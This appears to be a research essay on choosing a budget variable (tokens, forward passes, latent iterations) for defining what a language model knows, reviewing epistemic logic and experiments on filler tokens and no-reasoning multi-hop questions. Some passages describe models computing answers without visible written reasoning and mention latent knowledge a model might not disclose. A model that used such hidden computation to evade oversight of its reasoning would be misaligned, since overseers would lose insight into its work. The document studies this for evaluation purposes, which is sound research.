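# Choosing the budget variable for defining what a model knows

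## Why a claim about what a model knows needs a limit on computation

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. People claim, for example, that one model knows enough chemistry to be dangerous, or that another knew its own answer was false. Such a claim is incomplete without a limit on computation, because the same model can fail a question when it must answer at once and solve it after a page of reasoning. The limit could be measured in pieces of text, arithmetic operations, seconds of elapsed time, or the length of the longest chain of steps that must run one after another. The quantity used to measure the limit is called the *budget variable*. The choice matters because changing the budget variable can reverse the ranking of two models.

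*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests how well models combine facts when they must answer immediately. One question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The inventor Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The study uses facts that models already know individually, so a wrong answer suggests that the model failed to combine the facts, not that it lacked one of them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right, while Anthropic's Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Percentages like these go out of date within months, but for any given model, some questions will be slightly too hard to answer immediately.

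Suppose a model is asked which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, and it names the wrong element when it must answer immediately. When it can reason first, it writes that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, and it answers correctly. One could argue that it knew the answer the first time, because both facts were already in the network and it received no new information between the two attempts. One could also argue that it didn't, because anyone who had to act on the first reply would have acted on the wrong element. Both sides can agree on what the model did and still disagree about how much computation it can use before it is working out something new rather than consulting what it knows.

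### How a model spends computation

A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are typically words or parts of words. The network is a stack of *layers*. Each layer takes the lists of numbers that represent the tokens so far, combines information across positions, and passes the revised lists to the next layer. One run through the stack, from the input to a prediction of the next token, is a *forward pass*. An ordinary model makes about a hundred forward passes to write a hundred-token reply, adding one token after each pass.

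A model has a fixed number of layers. To name the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death in a single pass, it must compute 86 early enough for a later layer to get from 86 to radon, and a chain with enough steps will run out of layers. *Chain of thought* (CoT), text that a model writes as intermediate reasoning before it answers, removes this limit. Once the model has written "86", the number is part of its input, and the next pass can use it from the first layer.

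A *looped model* gets its extra computation in another way, by applying the same block of layers several times before it emits a token. Each repetition is a *latent iteration*, which updates the internal state without producing readable text. So "answering at once" can involve different amounts of computation in different models. When an ordinary model and a looped model each print a single word, the looped model may have gone through its layers many times as often.

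### The ideal knower

Philosophers and logicians met this difficulty long before language models existed. The standard formal account of knowledge goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who proposed in 1962 that an agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every world the agent considers possible. Write Kφ for "the agent knows φ", and suppose the agent knows both φ and that φ implies ψ. Then φ holds in every world the agent considers possible, and so does the implication, and therefore so does ψ. In symbols:

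(Kφ ∧ K(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Kψ

By the same reasoning, the agent knows every truth of logic, because these hold in all worlds. This is *logical omniscience*, in which an ideal knower knows every consequence of what it knows, however remote.

No real system knows everything that follows from what it knows. A person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win, as Scott Aaronson (2011) observes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. He also cites an objection from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that if knowers were omniscient in this way, nobody could learn anything by reasoning from facts they already had, as philosophers mostly do. Changing which worlds an agent considers possible doesn't solve the problem. Halpern and Pucella (2005) point out in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* that such changes alter some properties of knowledge but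 never remove closure under implication, and they conclude that the possible-worlds account suits only "ideal knowers".

Under the ideal account, the model knew the answer to the radon question, but it also knew far too much else. A model that has the axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem that follows from them, and the prime factors of any number, including the numbers used to secure bank transfers. The account also treats thinking time as irrelevant, so it cannot describe the difference between the model's two attempts.

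Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four ways to model an agent that doesn't know every logical consequence of what it knows. A theory can list the statements the agent knows, require the agent to be aware of a statement before it counts as known, let the agent consider impossible worlds where logic fails, or define what the agent knows by the output of its algorithm. If the agent is allowed to consider no world possible, each approach can represent any finite set of known statements, so expressive power alone doesn't decide between them. The choice depends on the theory's purpose. Aaronson objects that a bare list doesn't explain how or why anyone knows the things on it. Only the algorithmic approach includes computation in its definition, which makes it the natural place to start for a machine.

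### What earlier theories count

Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi introduced *algorithmic knowledge* in 1994. In the version that Halpern and Pucella give in the 2005 paper, each agent i has a knowledge algorithm Aᵢ. The algorithm takes a statement φ, the agent's local state ℓ (the information it has to hand) and the overall state s. It must stop on every input, and it returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The definition is then one line:

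Agent i explicitly knows φ in state s if and only if Aᵢ(φ, ℓ, s) = "Yes".

An agent can explicitly know φ and that φ implies ψ without explicitly knowing ψ, because its algorithm may return "?" on ψ. Explicit knowledge therefore doesn't require logical omniscience. The possible-worlds notion is kept alongside it and called implicit knowledge. An algorithm is *sound* if its definite answers agree with implicit knowledge, but the definition of explicit knowledge doesn't require soundness.

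The definition places "no a priori restrictions" on the algorithm beyond requiring that it eventually stop. A puzzle of Aaronson's shows how little this excludes. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2^43,112,609 − 1, and the puzzle is why "the first prime larger than that" doesn't count as a larger known prime. The description picks out exactly one number, and it is easy to write a program that is certain to find it within a number of steps that can be bounded in advance. Under the definition, an agent whose knowledge algorithm ran that program would explicitly know the number's digits. But people don't call this number a known prime. Aaronson's explanation is that no one has a *fast* procedure that provably produces its digits, and the definition doesn't require the algorithm to be fast.

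The definition gives two verdicts on whether the model knows the answer to the radon question. The model does not know it if the algorithm is "run the model and read off its immediate answer", but does if the algorithm is "let the model reason, then read off its answer". Each verdict is correct for its own algorithm. Pucella rightly notes in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* that a modeller can get a notion of "feasible" knowledge by choosing an efficient algorithm, for example one that runs in polynomial time. The definition still leaves that choice to the modeller.

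Halpern and Pucella work through an example that includes a budget under another name. An eavesdropper intercepts encrypted messages and tries r randomly chosen keys, so what the eavesdropper knows depends on the number of attempts, r. Suppose there are N possible keys and the intercepted messages use k of them, with k less than half of N. If the eavesdropper was not already certain to extract a message, the probability of coming to know it is less than 1 − e^(−2rk/N). With a million possible keys, five in use and a thousand guesses, that bound is about 1%.

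Other theories build the limit into the logic. In the step logic of Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis (1990), which Pucella lists among the approaches that algorithmic knowledge can capture, every belief has a step number. At each step the agent draws whatever conclusions one application of its rules allows. An agent that begins with p, p ⇒ q and q ⇒ r gets q at step 1 and r at step 2, so at step 1 it does not believe r. The unit is a round of inference, and an agent moves forward one step whether it draws one conclusion in that round or a million. The step count therefore measures the length of the chain of inference, not the amount of work.

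*Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (2024) mentions other formal treatments of limited reasoning: logics of perfect reasoners who need time to derive consequences, logics in which an inference uses up resources, a logic of budget-constrained knowledge, and models of agents who can handle statements about knowledge only up to a certain depth of nesting. These limits do not share a unit.

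Aaronson approaches the question from complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. In an example from Stalnaker, a person asked whether 43 × 37 = 1591 can confirm it with a little algebra, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9, but most people asked for the prime factors of 1591 are stuck. The two answers have the same content, so a limit on which facts a person can access would have to both include and exclude this one. Aaronson therefore applies the limit to abilities. On his account, knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge means having an internal procedure that answers a large family of questions "in a reasonable amount of time". A person can then have a fast procedure for multiplication and none for factoring without contradiction.

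Complexity theorists usually read "reasonable" as polynomial, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. This definition depends little on the design of the machine, but it applies only to families of questions that grow without end. Aaronson acknowledges that the theory therefore cannot explain why a person who knows the rules of chess does not also know the perfect move. Perfect play on an ordinary 8 × 8 board might take some 10⁶⁰ steps, but that number is a constant, and every constant is polynomial. A single question can also belong to more than one family. "Is 432,150 composite?" is an instance of a problem that people find very hard, and also an instance of a trivial one, because the number ends in 0. Aaronson thinks complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of omniscience in general, and he defends it as a theory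 of the limiting case, where questions grow without bound.

The chess objection seems decisive for language models. An evaluator asks a particular network a particular question, and a rate of growth doesn't determine how much computation that single case takes, so the evaluator needs a limit stated as a number.

The most recent of these theories does put a number in, though it limits information and not knowledge. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much an observer with limited computation can learn from data. They fix a runtime bound T, a function that sets how many steps a program may take on data of size n. They admit only programs that can assign a probability to a piece of data, and also generate a sample, within T(n) steps. Among these they pick the program P that minimises

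|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

which is the length of the program in bits plus the average number of bits that it takes to encode the data X with the program's help. The length |P| is the *epiplexity* of the data at T, the structure that such an observer can extract. The other term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that looks random to an observer with that much computation and no more.

Both quantities depend on the observer's budget, sometimes drastically. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. Classical information theory, which assumes unlimited computation, counts k bits of randomness in the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer restricted to polynomial time faces very nearly n bits. They also prove that the total, epiplexity plus time-bounded entropy, never rises as T grows. The reason is simple: a looser bound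 admits every program that the tighter one admitted, and possibly a better one. (The guarantee covers the sum, not each part by itself.)

In the paper's definitions, T counts the steps of a Turing machine, the idealised computer of mathematical logic. For real networks, the paper instead counts floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary arithmetic steps. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and evaluating it on D tokens takes about 2ND. The paper adds that a limit on memory could replace the limit on time, and that the difference between a fixed depth of computation and the variable depth that chain of thought permits may matter for machine learning. T also applies to the best program of any kind, whereas a claim about what a model knows concerns one trained network, good or bad. Such a claim can use the idea of a stated limit, but the unit and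 the tie to a particular model have to come from elsewhere.

### A schema for budget-relative knowledge

The pieces fit together as follows. Let M be a model, q a question, v a budget variable and b an amount of it.

M knows the answer to q at budget b, in variable v, if some permitted run costing at most b answers correctly and reliably.

In symbols, let R be the set of permitted runs, let cost_v(r) be what run r costs in v, and let δ be the error rate one is willing to accept. Then M knows the answer at b when there is a run r in R such that

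cost_v(r) ≤ b and Pr[r answers q correctly] ≥ 1 − δ

Because sampling makes a model's output vary, a "run" here means a fixed way of running the model, with a set prompt, cap on reasoning and randomness setting. An attempt that uses more computation than b counts as a failure. The schema defines *budget-relative knowledge*. Under this definition, it is consistent to say that the model with the radon question does not know the answer at a budget of one forward pass but does know it at a budget of, say, forty.

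One correct answer is weak evidence that a model answers reliably. Halpern and Pucella treat the output of an algorithm that can err as evidence. They define its weight for a hypothesis as the probability of the output if that hypothesis is true, divided by the sum of the output's probabilities under all the hypotheses being compared. Suppose a model picks the right option out of four. The chance of this is 1 if it knows the answer and 1/4 if it is guessing. The weight in favour of knowledge is therefore 1/(1 + 1/4), or 0.8, which is well short of certainty. To turn this weight into a probability that the model knows the answer, one also needs to know how likely that was beforehand.

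Repeating a randomised test can make it more reliable. For example, if a test for prime numbers wrongly passes a composite number at most half the time, ten independent repetitions bring that error below one in a thousand. But each repetition uses computation, so if a run consists of ten attempts and a comparison of the results, v should include all ten, however it adds them up.

Repeating a question does not catch a model that is right for a bad reason. A network that answers "radon" to any question about Tesla would pass every time. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) guards against this by training models on invented facts, such as that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, and then asking who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The models cannot have memorised the combined answer, because the combination did not exist before. They often succeeded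 when one fact was invented and the other natural, but failed when both were invented, unless the two facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt. The reliability clause should therefore cover rewordings of q and sibling questions that need the same steps. Choosing which siblings to include is Aaronson's problem of the family again and has no general answer, but an evaluator can at least publish the family used.

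The schema counts runs that use at most b, so any run that counts at b also counts at every larger budget b′, and whatever a model knows at b it also knows at b′. Raising the budget can therefore only add to what the model knows, just as it can only lower the total in Finzi and colleagues' theory. This would not hold if the schema required runs to use *exactly* b. A model may reach the right answer early, continue reasoning and switch to a wrong one, and we would then have to say that it knew the answer at a hundred tokens but no longer knew it at a thousand. With "at most", the short run still counts under the larger budget. The guarantee that knowledge never shrinks requires the permitted runs, the tolerated error and the family of questions to stay fixed as the budget grows.

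A model's threshold for a question is the smallest budget at which it knows the answer. Some questions have no threshold for a given model. If the network never learned Tesla's age at death, more reasoning will not supply it, except by luck. The choice of budget variable, v, can change which of two models has the lower threshold, because one can need fewer tokens than the other but more arithmetic operations.

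### Running the model and finding out how to run it

The schema counts the computation in a run but not the work of finding that run. An evaluator may try ten thousand prompts before finding one that gets a correct answer in five tokens, or may train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads an answer off the model's internal state. That work can take far more computation than the run itself, and training the model takes still more. By the formulas that Finzi and colleagues use, training a network with ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations, while processing a hundred tokens takes about 2 × 10¹². If the budget included all of this, the computation used to answer a question would be a negligible part of the total, and every question would seem to need about the same amount.

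Finding an efficient method also differs in principle from running it. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the remark that a task might have an efficient program that would take exponential resources to find. Whether M has a route to the answer that takes little computation is a fact about M, but how long people take to find that route also depends on their methods and luck. A careful evaluation would report both, as separate figures.

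But if the budget leaves out the search for a prompt or probe, a model could get credit for knowledge it doesn't have. The prompt could contain the answer, or the probe could be powerful enough to compute the answer itself, using the model only as raw material. Aaronson discusses a closely parallel case. Some philosophers have argued that a waterfall can count as playing chess, since one can always label its states so that they spell out a game. He replies that any translation from chess positions into states of water and back would almost certainly do all the chess-playing itself. A claim that one computation amounts to another is meaningful only if the translation is too weak to solve the problem alone.

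The same restriction belongs in the definition of a permitted run. The prompt must not reveal the answer, and a probe must be too simple to answer q without the model's help. Any computation the probe does when it runs counts toward the run's total. Evaluators have to judge how simple a probe must be, and two who judge this differently can disagree about what a model knows even when they agree on b and v.

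### Six tests for a budget variable

That leaves v. A good budget variable should pass six tests.

- It is defined for every architecture. Ordinary models write one token per pass, looped models repeat their layers, and diffusion models revise a whole stretch of text over several rounds. A quantity that exists in only one of these designs cannot limit the others.
- It is implementation-invariant: it stays the same when different software or different hardware runs the same function. A model does not learn anything when its owner buys faster chips.
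- Equal amounts are comparable. A thousand units in one model should mean what a thousand units mean in another. A variable can have a definition for every architecture and still fail here, as a token from a tiny network and a token from an enormous one suggest. A variable that passes both this test and the test of being defined everywhere is *architecture-neutral*.
- It is finite and ordered. Each run needs a definite cost, and of any two costs one must be at least as large as the other. The guarantee that knowledge grows with the budget relies on this. If the budget were a pair of numbers, such as tokens and memory, then one budget could be larger in tokens and smaller in memory, and neither would contain the other.
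- Outsiders can measure it. Many developers sell access to a model without publishing how many layers or parameters it has. An auditor who sees only text and a bill cannot verify a limit that depends on the wiring.
- It is relevant to the purpose. Someone who evaluates capabilities wants to know what a model can do for a user with given means. Someone who works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer, wants to know what the model has available that it might not disclose. The costs that matter to these two people need not be the same.

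The tests conflict. Time in seconds is easy to measure but changes with the hardware. The depth of a network's computation does not change with the hardware, but it may be impossible to observe from outside. Relevance matters most, because a variable can be exact, stable and easy to measure and still count something that has no bearing on the claim.

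## Tokens generated and forward passes

Developers charge by the token and cap the length of replies in tokens, so a token limit is the budget an evaluator is most likely to have available. *Tokens generated* counts every token a model writes after the prompt, including its reasoning and its answer. *Forward passes* counts how many times the network runs to write them.

For an ordinary model that writes one token per forward pass, the two counts are equal. An evaluator could state the limit in either unit and reach the same conclusion on every question.

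### Where the counts separate

The prompt is the simplest case in which the number of passes differs from the number of tokens. A network computes at one *position* per token, and it can process many positions in parallel if it already has the tokens. A thousand-token prompt can therefore be processed in a single pass, although that pass takes roughly a thousand times as much arithmetic as the pass for one new token. If the model generated the same thousand tokens itself, it would need a thousand passes, because it cannot start on a token before it has chosen the previous one.

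*Speculative decoding*, a common way to speed up models, can reduce the number of passes without changing what the model tends to write. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, say four. The large model checks all four in one pass, keeps them up to the first one it rejects, and adds one token of its own, so each pass yields between one and five tokens. The checking rule guarantees that every possible reply is as probable as it would be without the draft. A hundred-token reply takes a hundred passes of the large model without drafting and as few as twenty with it.

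Suppose a model needs ninety tokens of reasoning to reach an answer and the budget is forty forward passes. The model doesn't know the answer at that budget on its own, but it may if a small model drafts tokens for it. Whether it counts as knowing the answer then depends on a software setting, so the number of passes is not implementation-invariant. It is also unclear whether the small model's passes should count toward the budget.

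Some networks predict two or more tokens in a single pass without a draft model. If such a network keeps two tokens per pass, it writes a hundred-token reply in fifty passes. This can change the reply, because the network predicts the second token of each pair without the first as input. Diffusion models go further and revise many tokens at once.

One can repair the pass count by specifying a reference procedure in which the model processes the whole prompt in the first pass and then generates one token per pass. But for an ordinary model, the repaired count is the same as the token count.

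### What a written token contributes

A written token helps by giving the model another pass through its layers, at a new position, and by recording an intermediate result that later passes can use, such as the "86" that leads to "radon".

Most of the benefit of written reasoning seems to come from the record it keeps of intermediate results. Fangwei Zhu and colleagues compare written reasoning to the variables of a computer program in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025). They found that models did just as well when the reasoning contained only the intermediate results. When they replaced some of those results with random values, the final answers changed to match.

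Filler tokens, which have no relevant content, can isolate the effect of extra computation. A row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, for example, can be placed between the question and the answer. The same filler follows every question, so it contains no information about any particular one, and any resulting rise in accuracy must come from something other than the content of the added text.

*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a 2023 post from the research group Redwood Research, explains a limit on what filler can add. At any layer, a position can use only what earlier positions have produced at lower layers. A result first computed at layer 40 is therefore available only above layer 40, however many dots follow. Fixed filler adds parallel work without lengthening the longest chain of steps. A written "86" avoids this limit because it enters the network again at the first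 layer.

The post's example is computing the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Euclid's algorithm, the usual method, is sequential and would need more layers than the network has. But with enough filler tokens, the network could test a different candidate divisor at each position in parallel, then pick the largest one that divides both numbers.

### Experiments with filler

Filler tokens barely helped early models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with strings of dots, from none up to the token length of the longest reasoning they had collected for the question. Accuracy did not improve. The Redwood post found no gain for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. GPT-4 gained about ten percentage points on school maths word problems but nothing on number sequences, and it showed no clear trend on greatest common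 divisors, where parallel work should have helped. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that small networks could learn to use dots, but only when trained specifically to do so.

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported that recent models benefit from filler and from repeats of the problem, with no special training. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) then tested thirteen models on a version of his arithmetic task with five to seven nested operations, and on multiplying two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained ten solved examples. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 (about 200 tokens) came between question and answer in both the examples and the new problem. For most models, the researchers also supplied the word "Answer:", which left no room for written reasoning.

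Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. With 1,000 problems per task, chance would move each figure by only a point or two. Other models were less consistent. Gemini 3 Flash gained about eleven points on arithmetic, DeepSeek V3.2 gained seven on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic, and GLM-5 showed no clear gain on either. The largest jump, from 61.7% to 91.7% for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably misleading. The researchers could not supply the start of the answer through that model's interface, and the model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of attempts. They discarded those attempts, and the remaining problems were probably easier.

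The wording of the prompt might explain the gain, since a mention of filler, or any unusual text, could make the model answer more carefully. Baherwani and colleagues checked this in Opus 4.5, using the repeated word "pause" as filler.

| Condition | Multiplication | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| Filler after the question | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| The same, with no mention of filler in the instructions | 80.8% | 51.7% |
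| Filler before the question | 73.4% | 44.2% |

Removing the hint made no real difference, and moving the filler in front of the question removed most or all of the gain. Both results count against the objection. If the gain comes from computation, filler should help less in front of the question, because the network processes it before it has a question to work on.

Still, a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the network used the filler to work on the question. In one test of Qwen3-235B without solved examples, counting filler raised multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when the researchers blocked the filler positions from reading anything before them, including the question, so the gain didn't come from work on the question at those positions. Filler can also disrupt a model's behaviour. Lists of animal names cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy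 from 90.6% to about zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) also found that the best type and amount of filler differed between smaller open models.

Better evidence comes from models' internal states. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" They translated the internal state at each layer and position into the token it most resembled. The first atomic number appeared at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the question wrong, the two numbers were usually there but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled both facts but failed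 to add them.

They also tested whether the answer depends on these states. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the states at the filler positions from one run into the other. In the run that received the copied states, the answer to the other question rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On a system of equations, where the model has to compute every intermediate value, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. I think wording alone is unlikely to explain the results on tasks like these, which have a few definite intermediate values.

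### Who writes the filler

The filler experiments show that a limit on generated tokens or forward passes would treat nearly the same computation differently depending on who writes the filler. Filler supplied in the prompt adds positions at which the network computes, but no generated tokens or passes, so it wouldn't count toward the limit. When the model writes the same filler itself, each token requires a pass and would count. The benefit is about the same either way. Opus 4.5 scored 80.7% on multiplication with "pause" tokens supplied and 82.0% when it wrote them. In Brauer and colleagues' tests of Kimi K2.5 on systems of equations, supplied filler raised accuracy from 31% to 46%, and 25 counting tokens that the model wrote itself raised it from 28.7% to 45.8%.

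Repeating the whole prompt widens the gap. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models two copies of each query in a single prompt, with reasoning off. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and fell significantly in none. In one test, the model reads a list of fifty names and then a request for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21% right with one copy of the query and 97% with two.

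Repeating the list after the request helps because each position can use information only from earlier positions. With a single copy, the network processes the names before the request specifies which one the user wants. It processes the second copy after the request, so it can search for the right name. This may also explain why *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found no significant gain in reading comprehension tests from repeating only the question, up to five times. If the passage comes first, repeating the question doesn't make the network process the passage again.

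Leviathan and colleagues also padded prompts with full stops to the same length, which did not help. Their models included DeepSeek V3, so this seems to conflict with the gains Brauer and colleagues found from dots, but the two studies used different tasks and prompts. Leviathan and colleagues told the models to ignore the full stops, while Brauer and colleagues gave five solved examples that contained filler.

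Repeating the question did not change the length of the replies, so both versions of the fifty-names test use the same budget when it is measured in tokens generated. Under the schema for budget-relative knowledge, the model still knows the 25th name at that budget, because some permitted run finds it. But the budget no longer limits the computation, because it leaves out the repeated text. An evaluator can fix this by counting every position after the first copy of the question, whoever supplied the text.

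### The same text in different tokens

Token counts also depend on the *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, which varies between model families. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*. The number of characters per token differed by about 20–50% between the extremes for most kinds of text, and by 100% for emoji and the digits of π. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" took from four to nine tokens across the tokenizers they examined.

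Current models differ widely in how many tokens they use for the same text. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, ran about 2,000 sentences of English news through seven tokenizers. The one shared by Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 produced 84,000 tokens, while the others produced 52,000 to 54,000. Anthropic describes the counting service that Serval used as an estimate, but *M-GATE* (2026) reports a similar gap for the slightly older Claude 4.7 and 4.8, with 3.1 characters per token in English compared with about 4.2–4.8 for other families. Token counts can also differ between successive models from one company. Anthropic told customers moving from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens.

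No unit of text equalises both the room to write and the number of forward passes across models. By the *M-GATE* figures, a limit of 1,000 tokens lets a Claude model write about 3,100 characters of English reasoning and other models write 4,200 to 4,800. The Claude model has less room to record results but gets the same number of passes. If the evaluator sets the limit in characters instead, every model has the same room to write, but the Claude model gets more passes.

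Even within a single model, the effect of a token budget depends on the language. Serval found that French takes 31–58% more tokens than English for the same content, and that Khmer takes more than fourteen times as many with one tokenizer. A model that reasons in the language of the question could know an answer in English at a given budget but run out of tokens before reaching it in Khmer.

Even with a single model, the same string can have different token counts. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) describes an experiment in which models received the same prompt 100 times and only the random seed changed. Some replies had identical text but different tokens, which made the reply 7.7% more expensive in one example. An error of that size is tolerable for a budget, unlike a gap of 55–60% between two models.

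### One forward pass as a definition

"What the model knows in one forward pass" is the schema with passes as the budget variable and b set to 1. This limit is an attractive way to separate consulting knowledge from working something out, because the model writes nothing between the question and the answer.

A budget of one forward pass is too strict if taken literally, because many answers are longer than one token. The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits, and a model that needs three tokens to write it makes three passes. By the last pass, it can read the digits it has already written. In practice, evaluators forbid reasoning but allow as many passes as the answer needs, which is a slightly larger budget than one pass. This is what "no-CoT" means in the experiments on filler.

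It also leaves the size of the pass open. In Greenblatt's study of two-step and three-step questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 34% on three-step questions with 300 counting tokens added to the prompt. This is the figure given at the start for answering immediately. Without those tokens it scored 18%, as Brauer and colleagues report. The model wrote no reasoning in either case, so anyone who quotes one of these figures needs to say how much filler the prompt contained.

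Where the facts come from matters even more. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, with reasoning off, on questions that chain together facts from the public database Wikidata, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" In one condition, each model had to recall the facts and was tested only on chains whose individual facts it had already answered correctly. In another, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, among sixteen decoy chains.

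Every model answered all the two-step questions and at least 94% of the three-step ones when the facts were in the prompt. When the models had to rely on memory, they answered 37–64% of the two-step questions and at most 12% of those with four or more steps. These failures show that the models were not logically omniscient, since they had every premise but could not reach the conclusion within the budget.

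The network's depth probably explains part of the difference. To answer from memory, the network must recall the director before it can look up the year, and the year may be stored in layers that the computation has already passed. Brauer and colleagues cite a supporting experiment in which Eden Biran and colleagues copied the internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one. This gave the network another chance to use the intermediate result and corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

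However, having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of links. The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models could almost always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but they could name a point exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time. Each step in a chain of facts leads to one place, whereas a point in the random network has about three neighbours on average, and the model must also rule out any point with a shorter route.

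These results create a problem for the definition, because an evaluator could raise a model's one-pass score by including facts the model already knows in the prompt. The prompt would not contain the answer, but the model would no longer have to recall those facts itself. A claim about what a model can derive from its own memory should therefore exclude such prompts from the permitted runs.

### How hard a question can be without reasoning

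One can also fix the budget at "no reasoning" and measure how hard the questions can get before the model fails. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) does this for fourteen models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, software tool use and safety-related questions. It uses prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from reasoning before they answer.

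They measured difficulty by the average time a person needs with a calculator, paper and pencil, and also by the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini used to solve the question in any of eight attempts. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against difficulty and called the difficulty at which the curve crosses 50% the model's *horizon*.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes of human time, or about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. Across the series, the time horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691), and the token horizon doubled every 437 days (341 to 571). If the time trend continues, the horizon will reach about 25 minutes by 2030.

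The o3-mini measure avoids the tokenizer problem by measuring each question in one model's tokens, so the unit is the same for all fourteen models under test. It does not show that GPT-5.5 does 1,500 passes' worth of work in one. o3-mini may use more steps than necessary, and GPT-5.5 may have memorized some answers, since the benchmarks include factual recall questions. The narrower interval for the token trend is also limited evidence of greater precision, because Ward and colleagues accounted for uncertainty in the human times but not in the token counts.

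One weakness is that Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the human times that didn't come from existing data or small trials. The trend stayed roughly the same when the researchers kept only questions with measured times, which suggests that the model's estimates aren't responsible for it. It also held when they added questions that need long answers or several turns, where a model gets many passes even if it writes no reasoning. The researchers note that the three-minute figure is probably a lower bound, because models trained to reason may do badly when forced to answer immediately.

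The budget affects how fast progress appears to be. Ward and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study that let models reason. In that study, the time horizon on software tasks doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the two trends separate only after GPT-4. The researchers attribute most of the improvement since then to written reasoning and much less to what models can do in a single pass.

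### How the two variables score

| Test | Tokens generated | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Defined for every architecture | Yes, if the model outputs text | Only by convention |
| Implementation-invariant | Nearly | No |
| Equal amounts comparable | No | No |
| Finite and ordered | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders can measure it | Usually | No |
| Relevant to the purpose | Partly | Partly |

Forward passes, like tokens, fail the comparability test, but they fail because networks differ in depth. A single pass through a hundred-layer network can carry out a much longer chain of steps than a pass through a thirty-layer one. Fixing a reference procedure would remove the effect of speculative decoding, but not this difference in depth.

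Outsiders can usually get a token count from the bill. For hidden reasoning, they have to rely on the developer's count because they can't see the text. They can't observe forward passes at all, and with speculative decoding they can't infer their number from the length of the reply.

Tokens generated is a better measure than forward passes for comparing runs of one model, provided the evaluator reports the prompt and counts any filler in it. When comparing different models, the evaluator must also correct for the tokenizer, and the count still leaves out what the network does between tokens. That omission is modest for ordinary models but can be large for looped ones.

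## Latent iterations

A looped model can do most of its computation between one token and the next, and limits on tokens and forward passes don't restrict that computation. The budget could instead count latent iterations. Researchers have built these into models in two main ways, and the computation per iteration differs greatly between them.

### Repeating layers before each token

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped model called Huginn. It has 3.5 billion parameters, arranged in eight layers. The first two layers turn the input tokens into an internal representation, e. The middle four form a block, R, that the model repeats. The block starts from a state of random numbers, s₀, and each iteration combines the current state with e to produce the next:

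sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

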